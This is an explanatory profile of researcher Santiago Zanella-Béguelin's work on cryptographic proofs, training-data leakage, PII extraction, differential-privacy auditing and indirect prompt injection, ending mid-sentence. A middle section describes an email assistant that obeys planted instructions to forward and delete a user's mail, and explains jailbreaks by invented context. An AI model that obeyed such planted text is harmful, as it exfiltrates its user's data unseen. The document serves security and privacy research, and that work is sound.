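# Santiago Zanella-Béguelin on privacy leakage and prompt injection in language-model applications

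## Who is Santiago Zanella-Béguelin, and what problems does he work on?

Santiago Zanella-Béguelin is a computer scientist at Microsoft in Cambridge, England, who studies the privacy and security of machine learning. He started out in cryptography, building software that checks security proofs. His first paper on language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, dates from 2019, and since 2021 nearly all of his published work has been on machine learning. Two problems recur in this work: a language model can reveal text from its training data, and a stranger can take control of an assistant built on such a model through an email or web page it reads. He has published almost all of this work with co-authors, who vary from paper to paper.

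### Career

He earned a computer science degree from the National University of Rosario, in Argentina, in 2006. That year, according to the IMDEA Software Institute, a research centre in Madrid, he began a doctorate at the École des Mines de Paris under Gilles Barthe, working in a team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. He joined IMDEA in November 2009 and completed his thesis, *Formal Certification of Game-Based Cryptographic Proofs*, in 2010. His own biography on Researchr, a site that hosts conference profiles, also lists a job as a research engineer at Inria Rocquencourt, near Paris, and then one at Microsoft Research Cambridge, where he belonged to the Confidential Computing and Constructive Security groups.

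Those group names are probably out of date. Microsoft has since moved Confidential Computing from the Cambridge lab to the Office of the CTO at Azure, its cloud business, and renamed it Azure Research – Security and Privacy. Microsoft's publication list for the group includes his papers, so he most likely moved with it. Microsoft Research's undated *Security at MSR* page lists him with a principal-level title. He is still publishing on both problems. The paper index ML Anthology lists two of his papers at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about differential privacy and the other is about how AI agents can plan securely.

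### Security as a game

Zanella-Béguelin brought from cryptography the habit of treating security as a game with written rules. For encryption, the game goes roughly like this. A challenger generates a key. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, and the challenger encrypts one at random and hands over the result. The attacker then guesses which message it was. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's *advantage*, meaning how far the success rate rises above one half. They call the scheme secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. The rules also fix what the attacker knows and may do, such as whether the challenger will decrypt other messages on request, so a scheme that is secure under one set of rules can be insecure under another.

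Proofs in this style often work by changing the game in small steps. ElGamal encryption, the subject of an introductory paper by Barthe, Zanella-Béguelin and two colleagues, is a short example. The public key is gˣ, where g is a fixed element of a mathematical group and x is secret. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random y and sends gʸ and gˣʸ · m.

The proof then changes the game by replacing gˣʸ with a random group element. If this noticeably changed an attacker's success rate, the attacker could be used to tell gˣʸ from a random element, given only gˣ and gʸ. Cryptographers assume that no one can do this efficiently (the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption). In the changed game, the random element hides m completely, so every attacker succeeds exactly half the time. An attacker's advantage in the real game therefore cannot exceed the advantage someone could gain in telling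 gˣʸ from a random element.

Most proofs are much longer than this, and errors slip into them. CertiCrypt, which Zanella-Béguelin describes on his old homepage, lets researchers write such proofs inside Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. One of its techniques applies to two games that behave identically unless a rare "failure event" occurs. The attacker's success rate can differ between the games by no more than the probability of that event. EasyCrypt, a later tool, needs only a sketch of the proof (the sequence of games, plus hints) and passes the steps to automated solvers. *Computer-Aided Security Proofs for the Working Cryptographer*, which he wrote with Barthe and two others, won a best paper award at the CRYPTO conference in 2011.

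The Everest project set out to build a verified version of HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic, because a sound proof about a scheme does not guarantee anything about the code that implements it. According to a researcher's profile at Microsoft Research, the method is to write a formal specification of what the software should do, add an idealised statement of the security goals, and then write low-level code that provably conforms. Zanella-Béguelin co-authored several papers on F*, the programming language Everest uses, and on EverCrypt (2019), a fast library of verified cryptographic routines.

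Zanella-Béguelin's work had extended to privacy by 2012, when he, Barthe, Boris Köpf and Federico Olmedo published a method for verifying that a program satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a program's output. Game-based proofs compare two probabilistic programs, and differential privacy compares two runs of one program on slightly different data, so similar logic works for both. A 2013 paper applied verified differential privacy to smart electricity meters, whose readings can show when a household is at home. Köpf later also became one of Zanella-Béguelin's regular co-authors on machine learning.

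### What a model can reveal about its training data

Suppose an accounting firm wants an email assistant that finishes sentences in the house style. It *fine-tunes* a general language model, which means training it further on a smaller, private collection of text, in this case the staff's old emails. When a new employee types "You can reach Maria at home on", the assistant suggests Maria's actual phone number.

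The phone number leaked without anyone breaking into anything. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the next word of each text in the collection, and the number happened to come next after that phrase. The model learns both the general lesson of how accountants write and the private detail through the same process, which is why deleting the detail afterwards is hard.

Another attack, *membership inference*, can succeed without extracting any text. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the training data contained it. If the data comes from, say, a clinic for one disease, membership amounts to a diagnosis. The usual clue is that a model tends to assign an unusually high probability to text it was trained on.

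Membership inference closely resembles the games cryptographers use to define security. A challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to include a record in the model's training data, then gives the attacker access to the trained model. The attacker guesses whether the record was included. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues later built a framework of such privacy games.

To run this kind of test on a real model, researchers often plant a *canary*, an artificial record used to test whether the model leaks it. They might add the sentence "The alarm code is 493817" to the fine-tuning data. After training, they compare the probability the model assigns to that code with those of the other 999,999 six-digit codes. If the planted code ranks near the top, the model has memorised it. Canaries are convenient because the tester knows exactly what was added to the data. But a made-up sentence may be easier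 or harder to memorise than a genuine email, so a canary result is mainly evidence about records that resemble the canary.

Tests of this sort can catch a leak but cannot rule one out, since a cleverer attacker may turn up tomorrow. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that covers all attackers at once. A training procedure M satisfies it if

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

Here D and D′ are neighbouring datasets, meaning they are identical except for one record. M(D) is the model trained on D. Training involves random choices, so the same data can yield different models. P is the probability over those choices, and O is any set of possible outcomes, for example "all models that suggest Maria's number". The constant e is 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee: the smaller it is, the less one record can affect the outcome. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding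 the bound, and practitioners usually set it well below one divided by the number of records. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both directions, and for every O.

At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. This maximum rises to about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. In the membership game with a fair coin and δ = 0, the attacker can guess correctly at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52%, 73% and 99.97% for these three values of ε. A guarantee with ε = 8 therefore allows, in theory, an almost perfect attack. Much of his later work addresses whether any attack actually comes close to the limit.

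The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each email is a record and Maria's number appears in forty of them, the factor for all forty together is e^(40ε), which gives almost no protection unless ε is tiny. If ε and δ were both 0, the data would have no influence on the model, and training would achieve nothing. Every useful setting lies between these extremes and trades some accuracy for privacy.

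### How planted text can take over an assistant

The second problem arises when a language model is used as an *agent*, meaning that it acts through tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a web browser. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request such as "send this message to this address", which ordinary software carries out.

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, gives the example of an AI assistant that handles someone's email. A message tells the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an outside address, then delete them and the message itself, and the assistant does so. The mailbox's owner has typed nothing unusual and may never learn that anything happened.

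This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an AI system reads and follows instructions hidden in an email, web page or file. It works because the software passes the owner's request and the contents of the mailbox to the model as one piece of text, and the model cannot reliably tell the owner's instructions from text that merely looks like them. Schneier on Security likens the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack that hides malicious commands in database entries. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection because database software can accept commands and data through separate channels, which today's language models lack.

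Indirect prompt injection differs from a *jailbreak*, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules. Microsoft's Vanessa Ho gives an example of each in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*. A customer who coaxes offensive remarks out of a service chatbot is jailbreaking it, while a hidden prompt that makes an email assistant reveal confidential data is an indirect attack. In the second case, the user is the victim. The threat extends beyond demonstrations. In an account of its own defences, Microsoft (2025) ranked indirect prompt injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that outsiders report to the company.

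### "The Price of Intelligence"

Zanella-Béguelin's most general public statement on such risks is *The Price of Intelligence*, published in 2024 in *ACM Queue*, a magazine for software practitioners. He wrote it with Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Yonatan Zunger, all of Microsoft. The article describes hallucination, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks as three risks inherent in large language models. The four use "inherent" to mean that the risks follow from how the models work, so developers can reduce them but should not expect to remove them.

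Hallucination, the production of incorrect or incomplete content, can happen without an attacker. A model generates a likely continuation of the text so far, and a false statement can be a likely one. Larger models tend to hallucinate less, but the rates in the article still ranged from as low as 2% for some models on short summaries to as high as 50% on harder tasks in fields such as law and health care. Luke Crouch (2025) repeats these figures in *Mr. Brokebot*, a slide deck on attacks against AI agents. They describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they vary too widely for any single "hallucination rate" to mean much. Even a low error rate can make a mistake likely in a long answer. If a model got each fact right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, an answer containing a hundred facts would include at least one mistake about 63% of the time.

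The argument about prompt injection is that a model receives data and instructions through a single channel, so it may follow the wrong instructions. Jailbreaks are a subtler problem. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but whether a refusal is right often depends on who is asking and why. Crouch illustrates the article's point with a question about how pipe bombs are made. Some police officers and soldiers need the answer, other people should not have it, and someone making a documentary might also ask. A useful model has to take context into account, so users can get around its refusals by inventing context.

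Of these arguments, the one about injection depends most on a particular design. It would not apply to a future system that kept instructions and data separate throughout. The argument about jailbreaks still would, because a model cannot check a stranger's story, however it receives the words.

Because the model will sometimes fail, the article advises builders to put several layers of defence around it and plan for the failures that get through. Against hallucination, it recommends checking answers against outside sources, correcting errors after the fact, improving the retrieval of documents the model draws on, and comparing the output of several models or several runs. Against prompt injection, it suggests training models to distinguish instructions from passive content, giving them clear standing instructions on how to treat each kind of input, checking inputs and outputs, and setting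 strict rules about where sensitive data may go. Against jailbreaks, it adds filtering, continuous monitoring, and authenticating users so that repeated abuse can be traced to them.

Communications of the ACM, which also published the article, summarised the three risks as "a significant but surmountable challenge" to the adoption of language models. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) is less hopeful, arguing that general safeguards against prompt injection are impossible with today's models. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the article is optimistic about the system around the model and does not promise a model that resists every attack.

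That optimism is more justified for some layers than for others. A filter that stops 99 attacks in 100 is a real improvement, but an attacker who can send a thousand emails for free will still get about ten through. By contrast, software can enforce rules about where data may go even when an attack has manipulated the model. Zanella-Béguelin and his colleagues have pursued this approach furthest. It is called information-flow control, and it labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and blocks any action the labels do not permit.

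## What can an outsider recover from a language model?

Companies retrain language models to add recent text, to adapt a public model to private documents, or to remove the data of someone who has asked for deletion. Anyone who still has the old version can compare it with the new one. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019), Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues showed that this comparison can expose the text that changed. They presented the work in 2020 at CCS, a leading computer security conference.

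### Comparing a model before and after an update

Searching a single model for secrets is hard because most of the text it assigns high probability is ordinary English. The versions before and after an update, if trained on nearly the same data, give ordinary English similar probabilities, so subtracting one version's probabilities from the other's removes most of it. Phrases that became much more likely after the update probably come from the new data.

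The *differential score* measures that change. For a phrase of n words, t₁ … tₙ, it is

DS = Σᵢ [ M′(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ]

Here M is the probability that the old model gives the i-th word, given the words before it, and M′ is the probability from the new model. If "searched" has a 1% chance of following "Turkey" in the old model and a 31% chance in the new one, that word adds 0.30 to the score. A five-word phrase can score at most 5. The attacker can build phrases word by word, keeping only the highest-scoring beginnings at each step, instead of guessing whole phrases.

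The attacker must query both versions of the model and obtain the probability of every possible next word. An online service can withhold these probabilities, but a phone's owner may be able to inspect a keyboard model that runs on the device.

The team first planted canaries, five-word phrases such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", in the new training data. In most tests, the search ranked the canary above every other phrase it found. Canaries with rare words were easier to find. In a small network trained on 20 million words of Reddit comments, a canary made only of rare words scored 2.83 when it made up about one word in a million. A canary that mixed rare and common words scored 0.23 at that frequency, though it reached 3.04 at one word in 100,000.

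The method also worked on real messages. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained the Reddit model on posts from an online discussion group about Middle East politics. The sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in those posts and never in the Reddit data. Given the word "Turkey", the comparison ranked that sentence second, while an equivalent search of the new model alone did not rank it in the top 10,000. When the model was retrained on posts about ice hockey, the search produced phrases like "Minnesota North Stars playoff" without any starting word. Some high-scoring phrases, such as "partition of northern Israel", did not appear in the Middle East posts, so an attacker can learn the topic of private text but get the wording wrong.

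Diluting the private text with harmless text did not protect it when the team retrained the model from scratch. The mixed canary's score stayed between 3.03 and 3.04 whether the update included no extra text or as much extra text as the original dataset contained. Training the old model further on only the new data, which is how companies usually adapt a public model, produced even higher scores.

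This complicates data deletion. If a company retrains a model without a person's messages, the old model has the extra data, and anyone with both versions can search for what that person wanted removed. The company cannot count on every copy of the old model disappearing, since some users will be slow to install the new one.

The team tested three defences. One, differential privacy (DP), almost eliminated the signal, cutting a canary's score from 3.94 to less than 0.003. But accuracy at predicting the next word fell from about 23% to 12% at ε = 5, and to 13% even at the very weak setting of ε = 111. The models mostly predicted common words, so the test is weak evidence of how DP would perform in a model that people would want to use. Another defence, training on more public data after the private data and releasing only the final version, reduced one canary's score from 3.27 to 0.26.

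The third defence was to return only the few most likely next words from the updated model. The attack then recovered phrases that were less distinctive of the private data, and the predictions users received were as good as before. This defence is the least demanding of the three, but the company must not give users access to the full model.

### Copying a model built on a public one

An outsider can also sometimes copy a model that was built from a public one. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers with two parts: a public encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers, and one private layer, which turns those numbers into a verdict such as "positive review". They assumed that the attacker knows which encoder the company started from and receives a probability for every possible verdict. If the company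 had left the encoder unchanged, the attacker needed about 1,500 queries or fewer to make a copy that agreed with the original on every test input. If the company had fine-tuned the encoder too, agreement reached 82% at best, and the method did poorly on one of the two tasks. Ordinary-looking queries worked, so a provider would struggle to distinguish an attack from normal use. The results cover only classifiers with a single private layer, so they do not show that an outsider can copy a modern chatbot this way.

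### Three ways to recover personal details

A leaked name usually matters more than a leaked stock phrase. Lukas, Salem, Zanella-Béguelin and three colleagues therefore focused on personally identifiable information (PII), data such as names, addresses or phone numbers that can identify a person. Their 2023 paper, *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, distinguishes three attacks by what the attacker already knows.

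Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes, one of which reads "On May 23rd, ____ was admitted to the hospital", where the blank stands for a patient's name. In *extraction*, an attacker who has never seen the note has the model generate a large amount of text and collects the names in it. A name alone can reveal that someone was a patient, though not when or why.

In *reconstruction*, the attacker has the note with the name blacked out, perhaps because the hospital published a redacted version, and tries to restore the name. In *inference*, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right name, such as the hundred residents of a village. All three attackers can query the model and get probabilities for the next word, but cannot look inside it.

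An earlier reconstruction attack gave the model only the text before the blank and took whatever the model generated next. In the hospital note, that text is just "On May 23rd,", so the attack didn't use the more informative words after the blank, "was admitted to the hospital". Lukas and colleagues instead had the model propose candidate names, put each one into the complete sentence, and chose the name that made the whole sentence most likely. For inference, the candidates come from the attacker's own list instead.

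In the experiments, the team fine-tuned GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the energy company Enron, and Yelp reviews of health-care facilities. They compared undefended models with models trained with DP at ε = 8 and models trained on *scrubbed* text, in which software had replaced recognised PII with blanks. They also combined the two defences. They excluded PII that the original model generated or predicted correctly, to avoid attributing to fine-tuning what GPT-2 could already produce.

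For GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, the court cases gave these results:

| Measure | Undefended | DP (ε = 8) | Scrubbed | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PII in the training data that the attacker extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extracted PII that was really in the training data | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful reconstructions | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful inferences from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
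| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

AUC is the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a random training record than to a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so both defences made the model noticeably worse at predicting it.

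The paper claims that its new attack recovers up to ten times more PII than earlier ones. That figure comes from reconstructing names in the Enron emails with GPT-2 Medium, where the success rate rose from 0.67% to 7.26%. The improvement was about threefold for GPT-2 Large on the court cases, from 5.81% to 18.27%, and almost vanished for the smallest model on the health reviews, from 0.33% to 0.42%. The attack often failed because the right name was not among the candidates the model generated. When it was, the attack picked it about 70% of the time for the Enron emails.

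Larger models leaked more PII. Among the undefended models trained on court cases, extraction recovered 9% of the PII from the smallest GPT-2 and 23% from GPT-2 Large. PII that occurred twice as often in the training data leaked about twice as often.

The other headline figure, that about 3% of PII still leaks under DP, also comes from the court cases. The rate was around 2% for the emails and between 5% and 6.5% for the health reviews. An attacker would find the court-case output hard to use, because 97 of every 100 names would be wrong and the attacker couldn't tell which three were right. The inference result is more worrying, because an attacker with 100 candidates chose correctly 8% of the time, compared with 1% for blind guessing.

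### Why differential privacy and scrubbing protect different things

DP made membership inference no better than guessing but left some PII exposed. Scrubbing stopped almost all the measured PII leakage, but an attacker could still often tell whether a record had been in the training data.

DP limits the influence of each record, so it is better at hiding who contributed the data than at protecting the person the data is about, who may appear in many records that other people wrote. If five colleagues each send an email saying that Jane Doe has cancer, the guarantee weakens with every repetition, as it did for Maria's phone number. A company could aim for a strong guarantee for whole groups of records, but it often does not know how large the groups are, and the extra noise would badly damage the model. The experiments fit this explanation, since details that occurred only once sometimes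 leaked from undefended models, but the team never observed this with DP.

Scrubbing addresses Jane Doe's problem directly, but the zeros in the table overstate how well it works. Lukas and colleagues used the same recognition software to scrub the text and to count leaks, so a name that the software missed could stay in the training data, leak, and go uncounted. They cite a recogniser for clinical text that found 97% of names but only 80% of care-unit numbers. Such software also misses descriptions that identify someone without naming them. The team concluded that companies still need scrubbing alongside DP, and suggested that a scrubber could remove less by concentrating on details that DP protects poorly, such as those that occur many times.

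### Does releasing only synthetic text protect the original?

A company could also keep the fine-tuned model private and publish only text that the model generates. Other researchers could then study the synthetic text without handling real records. Meeus, Wutschitz, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this offers in *The Canary's Echo*.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on excerpts from film reviews and on news articles, then generated as many synthetic texts as originals. The synthetic texts were realistic enough to be useful. A classifier trained on the synthetic reviews judged real ones correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

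The attacker in this study tried to work out whether a particular canary was in the original data. In the most successful method, the attacker counted how often each word followed another in the synthetic text, then checked whether the canary's word pairs were more common there than in text from comparison models. The AUC reached 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news, although the paper's introduction gives 0.71 and 0.66. Attackers who could query the model itself reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.999. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times more often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

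Synthetic text therefore reduces the risk considerably but does not remove it. The leak is also narrower than in the PII study, because the synthetic text rarely repeated even four consecutive words of a canary. An attacker must already know what a record says and learns only whether it was present. That can still do harm where membership itself is sensitive, as in the clinic example.

The test also assumed an attacker who knows the rest of the private dataset, how the company trained the model, and the prompts and settings it used to generate the text. Few real attackers know that much, but the assumption makes sense for a company that wants to check a dataset against a strong attacker before publishing it.

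Meeus and colleagues found that such a company would need different canaries from the usual ones. A string of improbable words is easy to detect in a model, because the model has to memorise it specifically. But it has little influence on the film reviews the model generates, and as canaries became stranger, the text-only attack became no better than guessing. An audit with these canaries could wrongly suggest that the synthetic text is safe. The team's alternative starts like an ordinary review and ends with improbable words. With an ordinary opening of the best length, the attack's AUC for film reviews was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for fully artificial canaries and 0.74 for natural ones. The gains for news were smaller and less consistent.

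### Is it memorisation or good guessing?

The GPT-2 results are dated. The largest version of the model had about 1.6 billion parameters, and the percentages don't show how much a current model leaks. Two studies from 2026 revisit the underlying question with newer methods, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

A model might complete an email address because it memorised the address, or because it can guess the address from the owner's name in the prompt, since most addresses follow a pattern. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations. They tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, and measured how much of each email address or phone number was already in the prompt.

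The largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers when given the text that came before each one in the training data. For email addresses, the prompt already contained about 90% of the address on average when the model succeeded, compared with 50% when it failed. Recovery fell almost to zero in every language when the team counted only prompts that had little overlap with the answer. The strongest evidence against memorisation came from addresses that were not in the training data, which the models could not have memorised. At the same level of overlap, the models completed these about as often as the addresses they had been trained on.

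Part of the earlier PII study fits this account. In the Enron models trained with DP, no real phone number leaked, but email addresses of similar length did, and an email address usually resembles its owner's name. The criticism applies less well to the study's main results, because Lukas and colleagues removed the other personal details they recognised in each sentence before the attack and excluded correct predictions by the original GPT-2. Luo and colleagues studied only what models retain from their initial training on a huge web collection, not from fine-tuning on small private datasets. Their test also excludes any memorised address that resembles the owner's name. A correct guess still exposes the owner, even if removing the address from the training data would not have prevented it.

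In the other 2026 study, *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues did use fine-tuned models, and found more leakage than prompts alone reveal. A model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for a fixed adjustment to these numbers that makes the model more likely to output PII, whatever the prompt. They found such adjustments using only text that the models had generated, without access to the training data.

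They tested GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning on two email collections, one of them Enron. The adjustment recovered more training-data PII in 15 of 18 comparisons with simple sampling, and in 12 of 18 with prompts optimised to extract PII. The biggest gain was for Llama-3-8B on Enron, where the number of names recovered rose from 38,411 to 51,810. Some of those names may be lucky guesses, but phone numbers are much harder to guess, and for Phi-2 on Enron the number recovered with optimised prompts rose from 2,849 to 3,953. In one test with Llama-3-8B, however, the adjustment reduced the number of email addresses recovered from 3,840 to 273.

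The two findings are compatible. A model may retain few personal details from a vast collection of web text and many from a small set of private emails, and searching with prompts alone can miss some of what the model retains. The adjustment requires full access to the model's weights, so the risk is greatest when a company publishes a model it has fine-tuned on private data.

A company could use the same discovery as a defence by subtracting the adjustment instead of adding it. In tests on GPT-Neo, the smallest of the three models, Marchyok and colleagues recovered between 9 and 3,562 fewer items after subtraction, with little effect on the quality of the text. Against optimised prompts on Enron, subtraction reduced the number of recovered email addresses and phone numbers to zero but also degraded the model's output.

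## How can leakage be measured and limited?

The attacks on personal details and on synthetic text assumed attackers with different knowledge and goals, so their success rates are hard to compare. In *SoK*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), including Zanella-Béguelin, tried to make such attacks easier to compare. They collected researchers' existing definitions and rewrote them as games in the style of cryptography. They found many versions of membership inference alone, some with small differences that changed what a result meant.

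### Attacks written as games

Written out in full, the basic membership inference game has five steps:

1. A challenger draws a training set of n records at random from a population.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record z from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws z afresh from the population.
4. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
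5. The attacker receives z, the model, the training algorithm, n and a description of the population, then guesses how the coin fell.

The attacker's advantage here is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so it ranges from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for a perfect attack.

Because the challenger picks z at random, this game measures the risk to an average person. If the attacker picks z instead, the game measures the risk to the most exposed person, often someone with an unusual record. Other versions let the attacker query the model but not inspect it, or let the attacker add some of the training data.

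In attribute inference, the attacker receives only part of z, such as a patient's record without the diagnosis, and must infer the rest. In reconstruction, the attacker knows every training record except one and must produce the missing record to within an agreed margin of error.

Writing the attacks this way makes it possible to prove how they relate. For example, Yeom and colleagues first proved that an attacker can turn any attribute inference attack into a membership inference attack with the same advantage. Given a full record, the attacker hides the diagnosis, runs the attribute attack, and guesses "member" if it returns the right diagnosis. Here the attribute attack's advantage is how much more often it succeeds on training records than on other people's records, so guesses based on general medical knowledge don't count. A company that proves no membership attack has an advantage above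 0.1 has therefore proved the same limit for attribute attacks.

The reverse conversion is much weaker. If the hidden attribute has m possible values, a membership attack yields an attribute attack with only 1/m of its advantage. Protecting an attribute can therefore be easier than hiding membership.

Salem and colleagues also showed that resisting the basic membership attack does not guarantee resistance to reconstruction, because the reconstruction attacker knows almost the whole training set, while the membership attacker knows only the population it was drawn from. Resisting the membership attack does guarantee resistance to reconstruction if both attackers have the same knowledge. Even DP does not stop *property inference*, in which the attacker tries to learn something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it.

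### The MICO competition

In November 2022, Zanella-Béguelin and four colleagues turned the membership game into a public contest, the Microsoft Membership Inference Competition (MICO). In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2022) called resistance to membership inference "a strong indication" of resistance to attribute inference and reconstruction. The proofs in *SoK* support this claim for attribute inference, but they support it for reconstruction only if the membership attacker knows as much as the reconstruction attacker.

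Three of the contest's four tracks each used one kind of data: small images (CIFAR-10), shopping records (Purchase-100) or film-review sentences (SST-2). In each of these, contestants attacked models trained without DP, models trained with ε = 10 and models trained with ε = 4. The fourth track, DP Distinguisher, used all three kinds of data with ε = 4 and gave contestants the whole training set except the records being tested.

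For every combination, the organisers supplied 100 models with known training data for practice, 50 for a live scoreboard and 50 for the final ranking. Each model in the last two groups came with 200 records, half of them members of its training data. Contestants had full access to the models' weights. Their score was the share of members they identified while mislabelling no more than 10% of non-members as members, so random guessing would score about 10%.

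According to Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition*, 58 participants submitted 509 entries, and one anonymous contestant, tianjian10, won every track. The winner adapted LiRA, an attack that compares a model's output on a record with the outputs of other models, some trained with that record and some without it. As expected, models without DP were the easiest to attack and those with ε = 4 the hardest. Anshuman Suri, runner-up in the image track and a co-author of *SoK*, likewise reported in *My submission to the MICO Challenge* that the signals that identified members were much less useful at the lower ε.

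The winning attack used only the models' output probabilities, ignoring their weights and, in the fourth track, the extra information about the training set. The organisers concluded that attacks still had much room to improve, so the results are better evidence of what contestants managed in about two months than of how much the models leak. Access to a model's internals can matter, though. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026), which covers a later contest on models that generate synthetic tables, lists the same team as winner of both single-table tracks, with a success rate of 46% with full access and 25% without.

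### Using an attack to test a privacy claim

Developers usually train models with DP using an algorithm called DP-SGD. At each step, it picks each training record with a small probability p and computes the *gradient* of each record it picks, which shows how to change the model's weights to fit that record better. To limit any one record's influence, it shortens gradients longer than C to length C. It then adds the gradients together, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to hide the influence that remains, and uses the result to update the model. It repeats this for T steps.

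A program called an accountant calculates ε from p, σ, T and the chosen δ. The result is an upper bound on leakage that holds for every attacker. A successful attack supplies a lower bound, because DP limits how much more often an attacker can say "member" when the record really was in the data:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

If δ = 0 and an attack correctly identifies 10% of members but mislabels 1% of non-members as members, then e^ε must be at least 0.10/0.01 = 10, so ε is at least ln 10, about 2.3. A developer's claim that ε = 1 would then be false. Applying the same reasoning to "non-member" answers gives a second lower bound of ln(0.99/0.90), about 0.1. The auditor uses the larger bound.

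But the auditor has to estimate the two rates from a limited number of trials. With 1,000 non-members, a true false-positive rate of 1% produces ten false positives on average, but chance could easily make it five or fifteen. The estimate of ε would then be 3.0 or 1.9, respectively. Even if an attack makes no mistakes in 2,000 trials, the conventional method supports only ε ≥ 5.6 at 90% confidence. More trials would help, but strictly speaking, each one requires training a new model.

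### Getting more from the same trials

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, reduced the number of trials an auditor needs. The conventional method calculates separate confidence intervals for the attack's false-positive and false-negative rates, then finds the lowest and highest ε that any pair of rates within those intervals would imply. This range is too wide because both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes together.

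The Bayesian method instead assigns a probability to every possible pair of error rates. It starts from a standard prior distribution for each rate, Beta(½, ½), updates it with the observed errors, and multiplies the two results to get a joint distribution. For any value of ε, the definition of DP permits some pairs of error rates and rules out others. The team adds up the probability of all the permitted pairs:

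F(ε) = Pr[(FNR, FPR) ∈ R(ε, δ)]

R(ε, δ) is the set of permitted pairs, which grows as ε grows. F(ε) is the probability that the attack reveals a value no higher than ε. A 90% interval runs from the value where F reaches 5% to the value where it reaches 95%.

In the paper's worked example, an attack misses 35 of 100 members and wrongly classifies 25 of 100 non-members as members. Calculating a separate interval for each error rate gives a range for ε of 0.295 to 1.489. Using their joint distribution instead gives a range of 0.522 to 1.268, about 38% narrower.

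The team also audited real models, with 1,000 trials for each result:

| Model and records tested | Conventional 90% interval for ε | Bayesian 90% interval for ε |
|---|---:|---:|
| SST-2, no DP | 0.60 to 3.3 | 1.08 to 2.7 |
| SST-2, trained with ε = 4 | 0 to ∞ | 0.22 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, no DP, average records | 2.0 to 5.8 | 2.5 to 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 10, average records | 0 to 0.26 | 0.005 to 0.17 |
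| CIFAR-10, no DP, most exposed records | 2.9 to 5.8 | 3.3 to 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 10, most exposed records | 0 to ∞ | 0.15 to 6.4 |

Where both methods gave a finite range, the Bayesian range was 34% to 40% narrower. In a simulation of an attack that was right 60% of the time, estimating ε to within 0.15 took just over 500 trials instead of about 1,500.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tested a shortcut that runs many trials on each model. For models trained with DP, 100 trials per model gave nearly the same results as one trial per model, with a hundredth as many models. Running all 1,000 trials on a single model gave a large error for the most exposed CIFAR-10 records. The shortcut also underestimated leakage for models trained without DP.

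The team used a fairly simple attack, and a better one might reveal more, so the upper ends of these intervals may be too low. For example, a model trained with ε = 10 may be less private than the range of 0.005 to 0.17 for average images suggests. *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) also warns that treating one attack as the strongest possible can make a model look safer than it is.

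### An upper bound that does not use ε

A company that wants a guarantee against future attacks still needs an upper bound. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, derived one directly for membership inference. The team, which again included Zanella-Béguelin, expressed it in terms of β*, which is 1 minus the largest advantage any attacker can have. A β* of 1 means perfect security. For DP-SGD,

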